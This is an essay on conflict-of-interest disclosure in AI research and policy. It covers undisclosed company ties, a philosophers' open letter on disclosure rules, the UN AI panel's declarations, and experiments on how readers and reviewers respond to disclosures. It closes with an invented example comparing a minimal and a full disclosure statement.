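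About 20% of the papers mentioned a company tie in the affiliations, the acknowledgements or the statement of competing interests, but the search found ties for 49%. In 227 papers the authors declared that they had no competing interests, yet 42% of those papers also had a tie. The declaration was therefore of little use to readers, because it lowered the chance of a company tie only from 49% to 42%.

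The definition of a tie is broad. The most common kind was an earlier paper written with a company employee, and an author could reasonably think that a paper written with someone at Microsoft four years ago was not a competing interest in a study of Facebook. But in other respects the count is too low, because it misses consulting, shares, unrestricted gifts and a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of the journals' academic editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

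In their earlier paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues described researchers who named a company grant and declared no competing interests in the same article. They don't think these researchers were hiding anything. Someone trying to conceal a grant would be unlikely to name it. More likely, the researchers did not believe the money affected their work and took the question about competing interests to be about corruption.

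A disclosure rule that covers only authors would miss the company ties of editors and reviewers. Of the papers handled by an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. About 30% of the reviewers whose names were public also had a recent tie.

A case from AI policy shows how partial disclosure can fail. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 the article was updated with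 a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that all of them were expressing personal views.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which goes further than their evidence. People can list only a university because they are not writing on the company's behalf, and the identity of a Meta vice-president is public knowledge. Casper and colleagues also favoured earlier regulation, which gave them a reason to emphasise the ties. But the note they criticise is of little use. A legislator who reads it learns only that some of the 17 have another employer, and would have to look up all 17 to find out which ones work for a company the law would regulate.

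### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers began a similar argument in July 2026, when Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, and Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, published an open letter to their field's journals about conflict-of-interest (COI) policies. *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026) explains that technology companies now pay for a lot of work on AI ethics, through research centres, fellowships and consulting, while philosophers have almost no custom of declaring such money. O'Connor also worked on both of Bak-Coleman's papers, so the letter applies that research's conclusions rather than independently confirming them.

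*哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026) describes a letter calling for authors to report relevant industry funding, paid jobs, consulting, investments and personal relationships with company employees. Journals would send authors a standard checklist and publish the answers with the paper. They would also add disclosures to papers already published, and correct or, if necessary, retract papers whose authors had not disclosed a tie. More than 200 people had signed by mid-July, and an editor of *The Journal of Philosophy* said the journal would consider the proposal.

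Hardly anyone objected to disclosure as such. Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and says he has taken no money from the industry, accepts it in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. He thinks the rule should apply to philosophers too, even though a sound argument is sound whoever paid for it, because readers can't see which questions an author chose not to raise, or whether a strong objection got two sentences when it deserved two pages. Readers of an interpretability paper have the same problem, since they see the examples the authors picked.

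Kumar objects to disclosing past ties because authors would be judged by a rule that did not exist when they submitted their papers. This seems right for philosophy journals that had no disclosure rule, but it would not excuse authors in *Science* or *Nature*, which had one. A philosophy journal could invite authors to add a disclosure to an old paper without faulting those who don't.

He also thinks that "close personal relationships" with company employees is too broad. In a field as small as AI safety, friendships with company employees are common. If every author had to list them, nearly every paper would carry a list, and readers would soon stop looking at it. A spouse's job is different, because the household shares the salary and any stock. A rule limited to spouses and close relatives would cover the most serious cases and be much easier to follow.

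Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, worried that he might have to find out who had sponsored every conference trip of the past 20 years. Callender replied that drug companies used to pay for doctors' trips to the Bahamas, so travel can't be left out altogether. Requiring disclosure only above a minimum amount would solve most of Lin's problem.

The deeper disagreement is over what happens after disclosure. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to declaring it but asked whether journals would later refuse to review such work. Callender answered that the letter advocated "transparency, not disassociation". Kumar still fears that philosophers will use the declarations to decide whom to shun, because the letter compares AI companies with tobacco companies, and somebody who takes that comparison seriously would want the work to stop. Only authors who honestly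 declared their ties would then suffer. Journals could reduce the risk by promising not to reject a paper because of a declared tie.

Kumar's broadest complaint is that most philosophical work on AI is already hostile to it, since journals and grant committees reward people for finding problems. Callender replied that a handful of industry-funded scientists had an enormous effect on the debates over tobacco and climate change. Both may be right. If career incentives and charitable foundations also bias research, authors should declare more kinds of funding, as Kumar himself recommends.

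### Disclosure to an institution

People can also declare their company ties privately, to an institution that does not publish the declarations. In February 2026, the United Nations (UN) appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel that assesses AI for governments. They include a senior director at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The UN says in its *FAQ* that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, and that this helps keep the panel's advice impartial.

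No such declarations were public when the panel published its first report in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named its funders but gave no amounts or conditions, and contained no declarations by individual members. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

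Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September, after a newspaper investigated the panel's links with people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. A link to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and by itself does not show that any member's judgment was affected. But published declarations would have let readers weigh these links alongside the report in July, instead of learning about them from a newspaper two months later.

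Tucker and colleagues describe two approaches at other international bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, while a standing committee of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews declarations in confidence. People may admit more to a committee than to the public, and a committee can ask questions, but confidential review works only if the committee can act on the answers. Tucker and colleagues therefore want the UN panel to have both public declarations and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

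They also followed their own advice. According to a note under the article, Virginia Dignum had belonged to the UN body that proposed the panel, and the editor added that the website had received grants from one of the panel's funders.

Like the IPCC's committee, a university that employs a professor with a dual appointment usually has information that readers of her papers lack, in this case her plan for managing conflicts of interest.

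### What reviewers and readers do with a disclosure

Even a complete declaration helps only if people use it well. The best test with expert reviewers is a randomised trial in medicine, which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and two colleagues ran at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and published in the *BMJ* in 2019. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted over more than three years. Only some of the reviewers received the authors' full declarations with the manuscript.

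Showing reviewers the declarations made no detectable difference to their ratings of the papers' quality. Reviewers who saw them gave an average of 2.74 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.70. Where the authors had a conflict to declare, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so reviewers who knew about the conflict were, if anything, slightly more generous. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, which practically rules out disclosure having made them noticeably harsher.

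The reviewers were judging the quality of a manuscript, and drug company funding does not make a well-designed study a bad one. But a reviewer who judges only the manuscript may miss bias. In the review by Lundh and colleagues, company-sponsored drug studies passed the usual checks on method and still produced results that favoured their sponsors. The trial's evidence is limited because it took place at one journal in one specialty, and many of the declared ties probably had little to do with the paper in question.

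Disclosure may instead make ordinary readers react too strongly. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in who had paid for them. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the American government had. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials about as much as weak ones.

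The reviewers ignored the disclosures, and the doctors responded to them by lowering their trust by the same amount in every case. Neither group looked harder at the parts of a study where the tie could matter, which is what defenders of disclosure hope readers will do. The doctors saw only a short summary, though, and might have been more discriminating with a full paper.

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly, with advice from other students who had looked at it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20 if the conflict was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed.

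Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who had not been told. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned, or because they expected their figures to be discounted.

The experiment shows that disclosure can backfire, but its conditions were very different from a professor's work. The advisers were strangers who stood to gain directly from a bad estimate, and nobody would check their advice or remember it. A researcher who exaggerated what a model could do would risk her reputation if somebody repeated the test. That protection is weakest for work on secret models, because outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

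In experiments that Loewenstein and Sunita Sah published in 2014, however, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule could persuade some professors to sell their shares or turn down a consulting fee. It would probably have less influence on someone who took a company job because she needed to use the company's model.

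### Two statements for one paper

Most of these experiments tested simple disclosures, which told people that a conflict existed and little about how it might have affected the work. A more detailed statement might be more useful. Suppose that Ana Marsh, a professor at the invented Hollin University, works half time for an invented company called Larch. With her student Ben Okoro and her colleague Clara Lind, she finds a pattern of internal activity that appears when Larch's newest model is about to give a false answer. Their detector catches 88% of false answers. A minimal statement would read:

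> Ana Marsh is an employee of Larch. The other authors declare no competing interests.

This would satisfy many journals, and it is more than some AI papers contain. A full statement might read:

> Ana Marsh has worked half time for Hollin University and half time for Larch since March 2024. She did this research in her Larch time and owns Larch shares worth between $500,000 and $1 million. Ben Okoro is her doctoral student at Hollin. Larch does not pay him, but he signed a confidentiality agreement to use its computers. Clara Lind has had no job, grant, fee or shares from an AI company in the past five years. Larch gave Marsh and Okoro access to its model's secret weights, while Lind saw only the results. Other researchers can repeat our tests on an open model but not those on Larch's. Larch reviewed this paper for seven weeks. At its request we removed the model's size and one of our six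 tests, which covered medical questions. Our 88% figure is the average of the other five. Larch had the right to block any result about its own model, but not our results on the open model.

| What only the full statement reveals | Why it matters to a reader |
|---|---|
| Marsh did the work in Larch's time and owns its shares | Larch controlled the project, and Marsh gains if the paper makes its model look safer |
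| Okoro signed an agreement with Larch | He has obligations to the company, although the short statement gives him no competing interests |
| Lind saw only the results | The one author without ties cannot vouch for the experiments |
| Larch had one test removed | The 88% may be too high |
| Larch could block results about its model | If the detector had failed, there might have been no paper |

The reader can also work out how much the missing test could matter. The detector averaged 88% on the other five tests, so if all six were the same size, its true average is between 73% (if it scored 0% on the missing test) and 90% (if it scored 100%). A hospital thinking of using the model would want to know that the figure could be as low as 73% and that the missing questions were medical, but if it read only the minimal statement, it would have no reason to doubt the 88%.

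The full statement takes about 150 words, which most papers have room for. Bak-Coleman and colleagues published one of similar length with their own study. It lists conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, a paid talk at Amazon, and a Meta grant from which the author concerned received no money. Marsh may object to telling strangers about her shares, but a broad range like the one above reveals fairly little. On a paper with 50 authors, the statement could give details only for those who designed the study or wrote the conclusions.

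A harder problem is that Marsh may not be free to write such a disclosure. Her contract could forbid her to reveal that Larch removed anything, just as Epoch AI was barred by its FrontierMath contract from naming OpenAI as the sponsor. She would have to settle this with Larch before taking the job, while she can still refuse it. Hollin could help by approving dual appointments only if the company agrees to let professors describe their access, its review and any cuts.

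Even then, the statement would cover only this paper. If the detector had failed on two earlier models and Larch had blocked publication of those results, readers would not know, because an unpublished paper gives them no disclosure statement to read.
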